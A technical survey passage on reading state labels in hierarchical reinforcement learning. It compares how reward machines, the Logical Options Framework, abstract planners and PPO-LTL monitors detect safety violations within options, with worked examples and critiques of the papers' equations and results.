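Deeper hierarchies can also read a label at every step. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) lets one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. In one task, the agent makes a book. The top machine calls a machine for paper and a machine for leather, in either order, and then requires the agent to visit one more location. The paper and leather machines each require the agent to visit two locations in sequence.

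The hierarchy's position consists of the current machine, the state within it, and a call stack, which lists the unfinished calls and where to resume after each. A single transition function maps this position and a label to the next position. If the label completes a called machine, control returns to the machine that called it. If the label satisfies the conditions for a new call, the function adds that call to the stack. Otherwise, the position stays the same.

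The agent has a matching stack of options. The upper options correspond to calls, such as "make paper", and the lowest one picks the actions that move the agent to the next location. After every action, the algorithm reads a label, applies the transition function and then checks which options should end, starting with the lowest. In the paper's first worked example, the agent turns right and gets an empty label, so nothing changes. It then reaches the first location it needs for one ingredient. The lowest option ends, but the call above it continues because its machine still requires a second location.

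In the second worked example, the agent sets out to make one ingredient but happens to step on the first location for the other. The hierarchy moves into the other ingredient's machine. Both running options end, and the algorithm replaces the upper one with the option that matches the new position in the hierarchy. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call this decoupling because the machines change state according to the labels, whatever the agent has chosen to do. They contrast it with hierarchical abstract machines, an older method in which the machine directs the agent and cannot interrupt a choice.

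The same rule covers safety requirements. Some of the researchers' test grids contain lava, which the agent must avoid, and a rejecting state in any machine, however deeply nested, makes the whole task fail. If the agent steps on lava on the third step of an option two calls down, the transition function reads the lava label on that step and the task fails immediately. The researchers also prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent single-level machine, which accepts and rejects the same traces but may be exponentially larger.

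The agent's gain from these readings is limited because the method also learns the machines from examples. The first machine for a new task neither accepts nor rejects anything, and the algorithm revises a machine only after the machine misclassifies an episode. Until an episode has ended in lava, the machine may read the lava label and do nothing with it. The options still stop in that case, because the environment reports separately that the episode is over.

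Second, the upper levels learn only from options that achieved their goals, because training several levels at once can be unstable. If an option sometimes ends in lava, its own policy learns from the accident, but the level above does not. The upper level may therefore keep choosing a risky option over a safer one. HRM avoids this problem by updating the high-level policy whenever an option ends, even in failure.

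### Reading the label only at the end

If the agent in HRM read a label only when an option ended, HRM's termination rule would no longer work. Without labels, the machine would never leave u₁, so the option would never stop. The designer would have to write a new termination condition that refers only to the environment, such as "stop in the office cell".

The following example is derived from HRM's update rule and is not an experiment by Toro Icarte and colleagues. The agent again chooses between the direct five-step route and a detour, but it now has two ready-made options and the detour takes nine steps. As before, a delivery earns 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.9.

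| Route | Steps | Value with per-step labelling | Value with boundary-only labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, over the decoration | 5 | 0 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| Detour | 9 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 |

Boundary-only labelling again makes the direct route optimal, as it would for any detour of more than five steps. A larger penalty for broken decorations would not help, because the machine never reads the label that triggers the penalty.

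The result is the same if a single office option learns its own route. HRM's bonus of 1 raises that option's reward for a delivery from 1 to 2, which doubles the values in the table without changing their order.

More training does not correct the error. Toro Icarte and colleagues start every estimate at 2 and use a learning rate of 0.5, so each run of an option halves the distance between its estimate and its true value. Suppose the agent always picks the option with the higher estimate. With per-step labelling, the estimate for the direct route falls to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the agent stops choosing that route after breaking three decorations in three runs. With boundary-only labelling, it stops choosing the detour after three runs and breaks a decoration in every episode from then on.

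Reading fewer labels would have saved little time in these experiments. HRM was generally the slowest method per step and CRM the next slowest, which the researchers attribute to the extra learning updates. The baseline was the fastest, although it also reads a label at every step. Reading fewer labels could save more time if each label required a slow computation, such as running a large neural network on a camera image.

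Even with per-step labelling, the agent may accept some risk of breaking the decoration. Suppose the direct route breaks it with probability p. The value of that route is then (1 − p) × 0.656, which exceeds the detour's 0.430 when p is below about 0.34. An agent that reads every label correctly and learns perfectly will therefore choose a route that breaks the decoration in 30% of runs, because it loses only the reward it would have earned. A penalty of 1 at the moment of breakage lowers the threshold to about 0.15, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to about 0.03. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, so a designer who wants to rule out such routes has to limit p directly, before the option starts.

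## Task automata that advance once per subgoal

HRM updates its reward machine after every action. LOF, introduced in *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021), moves the task automaton only when an option reaches its subgoal, but it penalizes the agent for entering forbidden states along the way.

Araki and colleagues designed LOF so that an agent could reuse learned policies when its task changes. They argue that policies learned for the states of a reward machine tend to fit one path through that machine, so a changed task may require new training. LOF instead trains options that do not depend on the task, such as "go to the grocery store", and uses a planner to order them.

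### Three kinds of proposition

In the opening example, a driver must buy groceries, pick up a child and go home, without ever driving into the lake. If the driver's partner calls to say that they will fetch the child, the driver should skip that stop.

The designer writes this as a temporal formula and splits it into a liveness part (the errands) and a safety part (the lake). The liveness part may not contain "always", so a finite trace can satisfy it, and software turns it into an automaton with a single goal state. The propositions fall into three groups:

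- Subgoals, such as "the agent is at the grocery store", appear only in the liveness part. Each one holds in exactly one environment state.
- Safety propositions, such as "the car is in the lake", appear only in the safety part and may hold in many states.
- Event propositions, such as "the partner has called", are outside the agent's control. They have nothing to do with missed events. LOF's optimality results assume that the agent knows their values from the start of the episode.

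The agent must also be able to reach the goal state from every state of the liveness automaton using only subgoals, because an event such as the phone ringing may never happen.

### One reading per option

LOF trains one option for each subgoal. The option may start anywhere, and it stops when the subgoal becomes true. As in Sutton and colleagues' planning method, the planner then needs only the option's expected reward Rₒ(s) and its discounted prediction of the end state, Tₒ(s′ | s). It works on pairs of a liveness automaton state f and an environment state s, and repeats the update

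Qₖ(f, s, o) = w(f) Rₒ(s) + Σ Tₒ(s′ | s) Vₖ₋₁(f′, s′), where f′ = δ(f, L₁(s′), e).

The sum runs over the end states s′, and Vₖ(f, s) is the highest Qₖ(f, s, o) among the options. The weight w(f) is 1 in all the experiments. The liveness automaton has transition function δ, L₁(s′) is the set of subgoals true at s′, and e is the set of event propositions that hold in the episode. Araki and colleagues also sum over automaton states and over combinations of events in the update, but each of these sums has only one non-zero term when the automaton is deterministic and the events are known.

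This update uses only the subgoal label at the option's end state, so none of its terms change if the agent crosses another subgoal on the way. LOF therefore uses boundary-only labelling for the liveness automaton.

In exchange, planning takes very little computation. The experiments use no discounting, and each option ends in one known state, so the value of an option is its expected reward plus the value of the next automaton state at the subgoal. In one of the paper's examples, the driver must either fetch the child or buy groceries, and then go home. Fetching the child has a reward of −2, and the trip home from there has a reward of −5. Buying groceries has a reward of −3, and the trip home has a reward of −2. A greedy agent fetches the child and receives −7, whereas LOF compares whole trips, buys groceries and receives −5.

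HRM wrongly made a greedy choice between the two coffee machines. LOF avoids this mistake because each subgoal has only one state. A building with two coffee machines therefore has two coffee subgoals, and the planner chooses between them.

### Safety as a cost

In the simple version of LOF, which Araki and colleagues use for all their experiments, the safety part says only that certain propositions must never hold. A rule of this kind needs no memory, so LOF builds no automaton for it and adds a cost to the reward for each step:

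r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + c(L₂(s)).

Here r₀ is the ordinary reward, L₂(s) is the set of safety propositions true at s, and c is the penalty for those propositions, written as a negative number. In the paper's delivery gridworld, every step gives a reward of −1, and an obstacle adds a further −1,000.

The option's expected reward adds up these costs over the whole route, including the cells that boundary-only labelling would skip. In the office example, with coffee and office as subgoals and decorations as obstacles, the five-step route over the decoration has a return of −1,005 and the nine-step detour has a return of −9, so the office option learns the detour. LOF has no missed event here because the training algorithm checks the safety propositions at every step.

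The formula bases each penalty on the state the agent is leaving. An option's total penalty therefore covers its starting state and every intermediate state, while the state where it ends counts toward the next option. Taken literally, the formula gives no penalty for a forbidden proposition that holds only in the last state of the episode.

One reason a penalty is weaker than a prohibition is that the planner receives only its expected value. Suppose one route to a subgoal takes 20 steps and never touches an obstacle, while another takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance of sliding across an obstacle cell. Both have an expected return of −20. After training, the planner receives only that number, so it cannot distinguish the long, safe route from the short, dangerous one.

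The cost is also finite. In the delivery gridworld, an agent that minimises its total cost will drive over an obstacle if that saves more than 1,000 steps. If every route to the subgoal crosses an obstacle, it will drive over one however high the designer sets the cost. Araki and colleagues state that the optimal policy in such a case is to break the rule and finish the task, because they put a finite cost on breaking a rule and an infinite cost on not finishing.

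They suggest two remedies. The designer can avoid environments in which the task requires a violation, or can end the run as soon as a violation happens. They say the second remedy guarantees the safety requirement at the expense of the task, but a small example derived from their reward function shows that this holds only if the total penalty for a violation exceeds that for giving up. Suppose the only road to the subgoal crosses an obstacle, and each step carries a penalty of 1 without discounting. An agent that refuses to cross accumulates penalties forever, while an agent that drives onto the obstacle receives a total penalty of about 1,000 and its run ends. The best policy is therefore to hit the obstacle, which breaks the rule and leaves the task undone. If every run stopped after 100 steps anyway, standing still would be better because its total penalty would be only 100.

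The paper's main theorem states that, under certain conditions, LOF's plan satisfies the task specification. These conditions hold if every step has a negative, bounded reward and the episode ends only at the goal, because any policy that never reaches the goal then has a return of minus infinity. The proof shows that the plan reaches the goal state of the liveness automaton, but it does not show that the agent avoids every forbidden state.

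### Rules that depend on the past

Unlike "never drive into the lake", which always applies, the rule "after stepping in water, never enter the electrical room" applies only once the agent is wet. The appendix to *The Logical Options Framework* describes a general version of the framework that handles such rules with a second automaton for safety. For the water rule, this automaton has two states, dry and wet. It has no transition for entering the electrical room while wet, so doing so counts as a violation, to which the designer assigns a penalty.

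In the general version, LOF trains each option on the environment together with the safety automaton. The option's policy and expected reward depend on the safety state q in which the option starts. If an agent is already wet when it starts an option whose route leads through the electrical room, the expected reward includes the penalty for the violation.

The handover to the next option is difficult because the safety state at the end of an option depends on the route taken, even though the final cell is known. Araki and colleagues therefore write that the transition model must learn a distribution over the safety automaton's states, and their algorithm defines the model as Tₒ(q′, s′ | q, s).

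The update equation, as printed, doesn't use that model. Its transition term is Tₒ(s′ | s), with no safety state in it, and it computes the new safety state separately, as

q′ = δₛ(q, L₂(s′), e),

where δₛ is the transition function of the safety automaton. This applies the safety automaton once, to the label at the option's end. Araki and colleagues print the same equation in the published conference version. It may be a slip of notation, since the surrounding text describes the right calculation, but a programmer who copied the equation would get boundary-only labelling for the safety state.

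The following example, which is not from the paper, shows the difference. An agent must fetch a tool from either of two stores and then go to a fuse box in the electrical room. It starts dry. The near store is 4 steps away through a puddle, and the far store is 8 steps away over dry floor. From either store, the fuse box is another 6 dry steps away, and the agent passes through one other cell of the electrical room first. The agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each step and 1,000 for each cell of the electrical room it occupies while wet. A wet agent incurs the 1,000 penalty once, for the cell before the fuse box.

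| Plan | Steps | Value with a distribution over safety states | Value with the equation as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near store, then fuse box | 4 + 6 | −1,010 | −10 |
| Far store, then fuse box | 8 + 6 | −14 | −14 |

With the distribution, the model of the near-store option ends in the wet state with probability 1. The planner therefore uses the cost of going to the fuse box while wet, 1,006, and chooses the far store. With the printed equation, the planner applies the safety automaton to the label at the near store. The store has no water, so the safety state remains dry. The planner then uses the cost for a dry agent, 6, and sends the agent through the puddle.

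The water is a missed event here, even though LOF read every label while training the option. Stepping in the puddle brings no immediate penalty, so it does not change the expected reward. It changes only the safety state, which the printed equation does not carry forward. The simple version of LOF cannot make this error because its rules have no state.

The error can also make the planner too cautious. Suppose the agent dries off by walking over a mat, and it starts an option wet and crosses the mat partway through the option. The printed equation still treats the agent as wet at the end of the option, so the planner avoids the electrical room unnecessarily.

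Araki and colleagues also say that, during a run, the current safety state must be passed to each new option. If the agent updates that state at every step, it will know it is wet when it reaches the near store. By then, though, the fuse box is the only subgoal left, and the agent can't reach it without breaking the rule.

A correct transition model still leaves a smaller problem. Suppose the agent can also walk around the puddle and reach the near store in 6 steps. The best plan is to take that path and go on to the fuse box, for a total cost of 12. The near-store option never learns this path because its training ends at the store, which the agent reaches at a cost of 6 by the dry path and only 4 by the wet one. The planner therefore has to use the far store, at a total cost of 14. This conflicts with the theorem in the appendix that LOF's plan earns as much as the best policy over single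 steps. The one-state condition fixes the cell in which an option ends, but the agent can arrive there wet or dry, and the proof does not account for the difference. A designer could fix this example by adding a small penalty for getting wet, but the right size would depend on the rest of the task.

### Subgoals crossed on the way to another

As in the office task with the marked cells, an agent in LOF gets no credit for a subgoal that it crosses on the way to another. This adds no steps if the planner has a reliable map. When the shortest route to B passes over A, the planner can choose the option for A and then the option for B, which together take no more steps than going straight to B. The missing credit matters only if the agent crosses A by accident, for example because it slipped.

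A crossed subgoal does more harm if the task says when the agent must stay away from it. Suppose a truck has to deliver to c, then pick up a parcel at a and take it to b without passing c on the way:

F(c ∧ F(a ∧ (¬c U b))).

This formula meets LOF's requirements. It contains no "always", it uses "not" only in front of a single proposition, and the truck can always recover from a mistake by going back to a. Suppose a, c and b are three cells in a row, in that order, and the truck has just delivered to c. The option for a moves the truck one step. The option for b then takes the shortest route, two steps through c, because nothing in its training discourages entering c.

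From the delivery onwards, the full trace {c}, {a}, {c}, {b} does not satisfy the formula, but the boundary trace {c}, {a}, {b} does. The planner therefore records the task as complete after three steps, although the truck should have taken the four-step way around c. Araki and colleagues argue in the proof of the satisfaction theorem that the plan can only reach the goal state by visiting subgoals in an order that satisfies the specification, by which they mean the order of the chosen options. The theorem therefore guarantees that the boundary trace satisfies the liveness part, but not that the full trace does.

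The appendix describes a device that solves this problem, though it serves a slightly different purpose there. When software splits a formula into its two parts, a subgoal may end up in the safety part, where LOF does not allow subgoals. Araki and colleagues then create a "safety twin", a safety proposition that holds in the same environment state as the subgoal. In the truck example, the designer can write "after a, stay away from c until b" as a safety rule over the twins of a, b and c. The option for b then starts in a safety state where c is penalized, and training at every step teaches the option to go around c.

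This rule would work even with the printed update equation. The safety state changes when the truck reaches a and again when it reaches b, and an option ends at each of those points.

Safety twins require more training because the algorithm has to learn what each option should do in every state of the safety automaton, including states that the agent reaches only late in a long task. Araki and colleagues suggest learning all these policies in parallel, as some reward-machine methods do. Safety rules also lack the flexibility that motivates LOF. The designer can change the liveness part and keep the old options, but changing a safety rule means retraining them.

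### The experiments

Araki and colleagues tested LOF in three simulated domains. In the first, the delivery gridworld, a truck serves three locations (a, b and c), returns to a home base (h) and avoids obstacles. In the second, a two-link robot arm reaches for four coloured balls. In the third, a robot arm in three dimensions packs food into a lunchbox.

Each domain had four tasks. In the delivery gridworld, they were:

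- "Sequential": deliver to a, then b, then c, and return home.
- "IF": deliver to c and then to a, unless someone cancels a.
- "OR": deliver to a or b, and then to c.
- "Composite": deliver to a or b, then to c unless someone cancels it, and return home.

The researchers compared LOF with four other methods. One also used LOF's options but learned their order from experience instead of calculating it. A greedy method always went to the next subgoal that was easiest to reach. Another method had options but no task automaton, and the last was a reward machine with a separate policy for each machine state.

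The agent without an automaton could not do the tasks. The greedy agent learned as quickly as LOF but settled on worse routes in the "OR" and "composite" tasks. The reward machine agent learned much more slowly, and in the two robot-arm domains it needed about ten times as many training steps. Araki and colleagues attribute this to their choice of rewards, because the reward machine gave a reward only at the end of the task while LOF rewarded every subgoal, and they do not claim that LOF is faster in general.

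The paper reports that the reward machine eventually earned more than LOF in both robot-arm domains. But according to the appendix, the reward machine had not found a solution for the lunchbox after 10 million training steps, so only the two-link arm clearly supports the claim. The researchers had to break their one-state condition for that arm by making each subgoal a small sphere, because a moving arm almost never hits an exact point at an exact speed. A policy trained on the whole task may then learn to swing through one sphere in a way that helps it reach the next, whereas training an option on one subgoal does not encourage this.

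LOF's best result was that its planner, using options it had already learned, found a good plan for a new task in 10 to 50 retraining steps, without further experience in the environment. The version that learned the order from experience needed about 50 to 250. In the published version's abstract, Araki and colleagues limit the figure of 10 to 50 steps to their own benchmarks.

The experiments provide little evidence about missed events. The researchers used cumulative reward as a proxy for satisfaction because an agent can earn the maximum only if it satisfies the task. A maximum score is therefore good evidence that the agent hit no obstacle, but a slightly lower score could mean either a longer route or a collision. For the gridworld, the researchers also rescaled the scores so that they ran from the lowest possible return to the highest. If an agent gets the lowest return by spending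 all 100 steps of an episode on obstacles, a single collision changes the score by about 1%.

Only the gridworld had obstacles, and the rule about them did not depend on earlier events. None of the four tasks forbids a subgoal at any stage, so crossing one could not make a task fail. Kauffman and colleagues would call these tasks tolerant of extra subgoal labels. An agent could have performed perfectly on all four using the printed safety equation and a planner that ignored every crossed subgoal.

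The researchers trained ten policies for each task and method in the gridworld, and one for each robot-arm task. They tested the lunchbox policy on only two runs at a time.

### Choosing how finely to plan

A planner can choose its step size according to the propositions that matter at each stage, instead of always reading labels at subgoals. *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this, called an Abstract Product MDP, and applies it to a drone that follows spoken commands. The model describes the drone's world as grid cells at level 0, which are grouped into rooms at level 1 and floors at level 2. A single action at level 1 takes the drone from one room to another, however many cells it crosses.

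The method translates the command into a temporal formula, converts the formula into an automaton, and lists every path from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state. Each edge on a path becomes a subproblem with two conditions. The goal condition describes the labels that move the automaton along the edge, and the stay condition describes the labels that leave it in its current state. The drone receives a large reward for meeting the goal condition, a large penalty for a label that meets neither condition, and a small penalty for every other step. The planner solves each subproblem at the lowest level among the propositions in its two conditions, and starts the next subproblem where the last one ended. It does this for every path and keeps the shortest plan.

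In one of the paper's examples, the drone must visit landmark 1, then the red room, then the blue room. A landmark is a single cell, so the planner solves the first subproblem cell by cell. The later subproblem involves only rooms, and the planner solves it room by room.

The stay condition is the same as the self-loop condition. A plan at room level skips the labels of individual cells, which makes no difference if neither condition mentions a cell. The lowest level mentioned in either condition has to set the planning level, as one of the drone's test commands shows: "Avoid landmark two until you have been to the blue room." A room-level plan could take the drone directly over landmark two in the middle of an action, and the automaton would never receive the label. Because the command mentions a landmark, the planner works at cell level and reads every cell. Oh and colleagues explain more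 generally that a plan at a higher level cannot guarantee a constraint from a lower one.

The argument assumes that a room-level action never passes through a third room on its way from one room to the next. Otherwise, passing through a forbidden room could be a missed event even at the right level. This assumption is easy to satisfy in a tidy grid of rooms, but a learned action would need checking.

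The plans can also be longer than necessary. When a subgoal is a room with several cells, the planner picks the cell that is easiest to reach, without considering the next subgoal. LOF avoids this problem by requiring each subgoal to be a single state, but that would prevent a designer from using a whole room as a subgoal.

Oh and colleagues measured the savings by comparing their method with a planner that solved the whole problem cell by cell. They generated 100 random tasks for each of two simulated worlds, one of 6 by 4 by 3 cells and the other of 30 by 20 by 6.

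| World | Propositions in the tasks | Tasks in which the abstract planner was faster | Tasks in which it needed fewer value updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | cells, rooms and floors | 72 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Large | cells, rooms and floors | 86 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Small | rooms and floors only | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Large | rooms and floors only | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

According to the paper's abstract, the method is faster in over 95% of tasks, but this figure holds only for tasks without landmarks. The gain is smaller for mixed tasks because a single landmark means a whole subproblem must be solved at cell level. In the small world, solving several subproblems sometimes took more time than the method saved.

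Oh and colleagues counted seconds and value updates but not violations, so their results show how much computing time careful reading takes, but not how often a planner without it would break a rule. Of the five forms of task in their random tests, only "not a until b" gives the drone anything to avoid. They also did not test what goes wrong when their planner runs at too high a level.

*The Logical Options Framework* doesn't contain such a comparison either. Its reward-machine baseline reads a label at every step, but it also differs from LOF in its rewards and in how it learns, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, HRM, CRM and the baseline all read a label at every step. To test the effect directly, one could plan twice for the same task with the same trained options, once with labels from every step and once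 with labels from boundaries only, and count the violations on the full trace. None of these three groups reports such a test, so the case against boundary-only labelling in this setting is supported by worked examples and proofs about automata, but not by a measured rate of missed events.

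## Monitors that follow every step inside an option

A monitor can read the label of every environment step and update the automaton, even if the planner chooses options only at boundaries. HRM also reads every label, but it ends an option whenever the reward machine changes state. A separate monitor can leave the option running and pass its result to the planner at the next boundary.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor as a Moore machine, which is an automaton whose output depends only on its current state. After each observation, the machine moves to a new state and outputs "true", "false" or "?", where "?" means that the observations so far are inconclusive. On the five-step route over the decoration, a monitor for "always not d" outputs "?" after the first two steps and "false" after the third. It still outputs "false" at step 5, when the option ends in the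 office, so the planner gets the right verdict without having tracked each step itself.

The designer has to decide whether a "false" should also interrupt the option. Interrupting it can prevent a second broken decoration, but a robot that stops halfway across a road may cause a worse accident than the one that triggered the "false".

### What the planner needs at a boundary

The derivation that follows is ordinary automata theory applied to options, and it does not come from a paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning.

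Let q be the automaton's state when an option starts, and let w = L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ be the labels after each of the option's k steps. The label at the start belongs to the previous option, so the automaton reads every label exactly once. Let δ*(q, w) be the state the automaton reaches from q after reading w.

If the agent knows q, it can discard w and keep only δ*(q, w), because every later verdict depends only on that state and the labels still to come. In the coffee task, this reduces the option's history to one of four states: no coffee yet (u₀), has coffee (u₁), delivered, or broken. The verdict alone is not enough, because a monitor for this task outputs "?" in both u₀ and u₁, although the agent should fetch coffee in u₀ and go to the office in u₁.

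An option that the designer wants to reuse may start in any automaton state. A summary of one run then has to cover all of them, so it becomes a map from start states to end states:

f_w(q) = δ*(q, w).

The agent can build this map while the option runs. At the start of the option, the map sends every state to itself. After each step, the agent updates every entry by applying δ to it and the new label. This takes four look-ups per step for the coffee automaton, but the detector that produces the label runs only once. CRM uses the same method for single steps to work out what the reward machine would have done from its other states.

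The table gives the maps for three runs and two combinations. "Delivered" and "broken" are final, so they always map to themselves.

| Run | Labels | End state from u₀ | End state from u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee run | { }, {c} | u₁ | u₁ |
| Office run | { }, { }, {o} | u₀ | delivered |
| Office run over the decoration | { }, { }, {d}, { }, {o} | broken | broken |
| Coffee run, then office run | { }, {c}, { }, { }, {o} | delivered | delivered |
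| Office run, then coffee run | { }, { }, {o}, { }, {c} | u₁ | delivered |

The last two rows can be computed from the first two without rereading the labels. If the agent starts in state q and runs w and then v, it ends in f_v(f_w(q)). For example, the coffee run leads from u₀ to u₁, and the office run leads from u₁ to "delivered". A planner can chain any number of options this way.

A summary of a label sequence that keeps less information than its map is not always enough. If two label sequences have different maps, they lead to different end states from at least one start state. In an automaton without redundant states, some continuation succeeds from one of those end states and fails from the other. A planner that treated the two sequences as equal would misjudge that continuation for one of them.

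The map is valid only if the option behaves the same way in every automaton state, as "walk to the office cell" does. HRM's options don't meet this condition because where they stop depends on the reward machine's state, so the agent needs a separate summary for each start state. If the automaton gives rewards along the way, each entry must also include the discounted reward collected from that start state.

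### Random environments

When the environment is random, the same option can produce different labels on different runs, and the planner needs probabilities. For an option o started in environment state s with the automaton in q, the model becomes

Mₒ(s′, q′ | s, q) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr(o ends after k steps in s′, with the automaton in q′).

The model Mₒ is Sutton and colleagues' discounted prediction of the end state, applied to pairs of environment state and automaton state. The Logical Options Framework describes this model in words but omits it from its printed update equation. An agent can compute Mₒ one step at a time. Suppose the first action leads to state x, whose label moves the automaton to y. If the option stops there, the agent adds γ to the entry for (x, y). Otherwise, it adds γ times the model's prediction from (x, y). Averaging over all possible actions and next states gives Mₒ.

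When the option's policy is fixed, the pairs form a product Markov chain, a random process in which the next pair depends only on the current one. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) designs monitors for traces of such pairs. These monitors output a verdict and a degree of confidence, but they do not plan.

The model has to be a joint distribution over where the option ends and what the monitor has recorded. Suppose an option ends at the east door or the west door with equal probability, and the agent gets wet only on the way to the east door. Half of all runs end at the west door and half end wet, but no run ends wet at the west door. A planner that stored the two probabilities separately and multiplied them would calculate a 25% chance of that outcome. If entering the electrical room wet carries a penalty of 1,000, the planner would calculate an expected penalty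 of 250 whichever door the room is behind. The true figure is 0 for the west door and 500 for the east door.

In the office building, an ordinary option model has 108 × 108 = 11,664 entries. A full joint table that also tracks a two-state safety automaton (dry or wet) has four times as many, or 46,656. If every run of the option ends in the same cell, as the Logical Options Framework requires, the table needs only 432 entries.

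### Flags and lost order

For some requirements, a one-bit flag is enough to store the map. In the two-state automaton for "always not d", a label without d maps each state to itself, and a label with d maps both states to "violated". Every label sequence therefore produces one of only two maps, so the flag only has to record whether d has occurred.

On the five-step route, the flag after each step is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If the next option is clean, its flag is 0, and the episode's flag is "1 or 0", which is 1. Because the monitor stores the flag, the environment does not have to preserve any evidence, such as broken pieces on the floor. The flag is exact for any rule of this form, but it cannot count broken decorations. One flag can serve several such rules if the designer does not care which one the agent broke.

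One flag per proposition loses the order of events, just as propositions that stay true do. In the task "a, then b", for example, the automaton has the states q₀ (waiting for a), q₁ (waiting for b) and q₂ (done).

| Labels | Flags for a and b | End state from q₀ | End state from q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b} | 1, 1 | q₂ | q₂ |
| {b}, {a} | 1, 1 | q₁ | q₂ |

Both rows have the same flags, but only the first run completes the task from q₀. The loss is harmless from q₁, where only b still matters.

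*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) also uses "a, then b" as its worked example. Its ordinary monitor for this example has three states. The paper also presents a quantitative monitor, in which a proposition can be true to a degree between 0 and 1 and registers store running minimums and maximums. A running maximum is a graded flag, so order needs the same care. One of the printed register updates combines the present value of a with the highest value of b so far. Taken literally, this register reaches 1 on {b}, {a} and stays at 0 on {a}, {b}, the reverse of what "a, then b" requires. The paper prints only some of the updates and includes a theorem that the complete monitor computes the right value, but a programmer should test any implementation on both orders.

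A shortened list of labels keeps their order. When Parać and colleagues learn reward machines from examples, they delete consecutive copies of the same label, so that { }, {c}, {c}, { }, {o} becomes { }, {c}, { }, {o}. This loses nothing if the requirement is stutter-invariant. The list can grow without limit if the labels keep changing, whereas the map always has one entry per automaton state. But the list does not depend on the automaton, so if the designer changes the task, the agent can run the stored lists through the new automaton, whereas it would have to discard the old maps. The Logical Options Framework was built for quick changes of task, so lists may suit that setting better.

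### Recent systems

Several recent systems run a monitor at every environment step. None of them uses options, so they test the monitor without the hierarchy.

In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) build reward machines from a language that engineers use to check running software. The monitor processes one event for each state-action pair. Its rules can store values, so a single rule can require the agent to walk some distance north and then the same distance south. The monitor gives one of four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false or false.

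One of their experiments compared agents that could see the monitor's state with an agent trained in RMLGym, an earlier tool that bases rewards on the verdict and hides the state. The agent moves on a grid of letters and has to visit A, B, C and D in order. Moving onto C is progress if the agent has already visited A and B, and failure if it hasn't. After 1,000 training episodes, the agents that could see the state succeeded consistently, even in a version that gave no extra rewards for progress, while the RMLGym agent did not learn the task reliably. The result supports giving a planner the monitor's state at a boundary, and not only the verdict. The researchers leave tests in safety-related environments to future work, so the experiment provides little evidence about preventing violations.

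Adalat and Belardinelli also produce one reward per time step, and they treat safety rules separately. Once the agent violates a safety rule, the monitor outputs a fixed penalty, zero or negative, at every remaining step. On the five-step route, the agent would receive the penalty at step 3 and again in the office, where it would otherwise have earned 1. Even a planner that used only the last reward of the option would detect the violation. However, a negative penalty punishes earlier violations of the same rule more heavily. With a penalty of 1 per step in a 100-step episode, the total penalty before discounting is 98 for breaking a decoration at step 3 and only 3 for breaking one at step 98.

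#### PPO-LTL

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PPO-LTL, which builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each temporal formula has an automaton that advances with every environment step. When the automaton takes a transition that signals a violation, the monitor outputs a cost weighted by how serious the rule is.

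The algorithm is designed to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. It multiplies the cost by a number λ and subtracts the result from the reward. Because λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it, the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance. A limit on expected cost still permits some violations, as long as they are rare enough or have a low enough cost.

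Zhang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100,000 training steps and three random seeds per method. The ranges are the spreads they reported.

| Method | Collision rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO-LTL, strict cost limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO-LTL, looser cost limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |

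The strict version's collision rate is 45% lower than plain PPO's, but the difference is about as large as either method's spread, and there were only three seeds. The same results list 154.3 collisions for the strict version and 8.0 for plain PPO, even though the strict version's episodes were much shorter. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar count, 164.3, as evidence that a competing method drives recklessly. They define the violation rate as violations divided by total steps, but the listed collision counts and episode lengths do not give the listed rates.

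It is also unclear how much the temporal rules contributed. A version of PPO-LTL without the collision rule had a collision rate of 0.159, close to the best result. Four versions that penalised only collisions, without temporal rules, had rates between 0.193 and 0.346, again with wide spreads.

In the second environment, ZonesEnv, a simulated robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". The robot hit walls at a rate of 3.7% with plain PPO and 4.3% or 4.7% with the two versions of PPO-LTL. Hitting a wall does not break a zone rule, so these figures do not measure how well the robot followed the rules the automaton was meant to enforce. The paper gives a violation cost for the zone rules only for one competing method.

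### What reading every step costs

Per-step labelling needs more detector calls. Over a 100-step option, a monitor calls the detector 100 times, while an agent that reads labels only at the end of the option calls it once. If the detector is a neural network that takes 50 milliseconds per image, the monitor needs 5 seconds of computing per option instead of 0.05.

When labels are easy to compute, the automaton adds very little training time. Training PPO-LTL for 200,000 steps in ZonesEnv took 235.3 seconds, compared with 226.3 for plain PPO, an increase of 4%. In CARLA the increase was 0.8%, smaller than the variation between runs. These figures include the time spent updating λ. They come from simulators, where a program can look up a collision in the simulation's data, whereas a robot has to detect it.

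Tracking the automaton also gives the planner more states. Ten independent rules with two automaton states each can multiply the number of environment states by up to 1,024. In Donnelly and colleagues' system, the number of monitor states can be infinite because a rule may store an unbounded count. Standard tabular learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge. Adalat and Belardinelli's quantitative monitors store the history as real numbers in registers, so a planner would have to carry those numbers across each boundary too.

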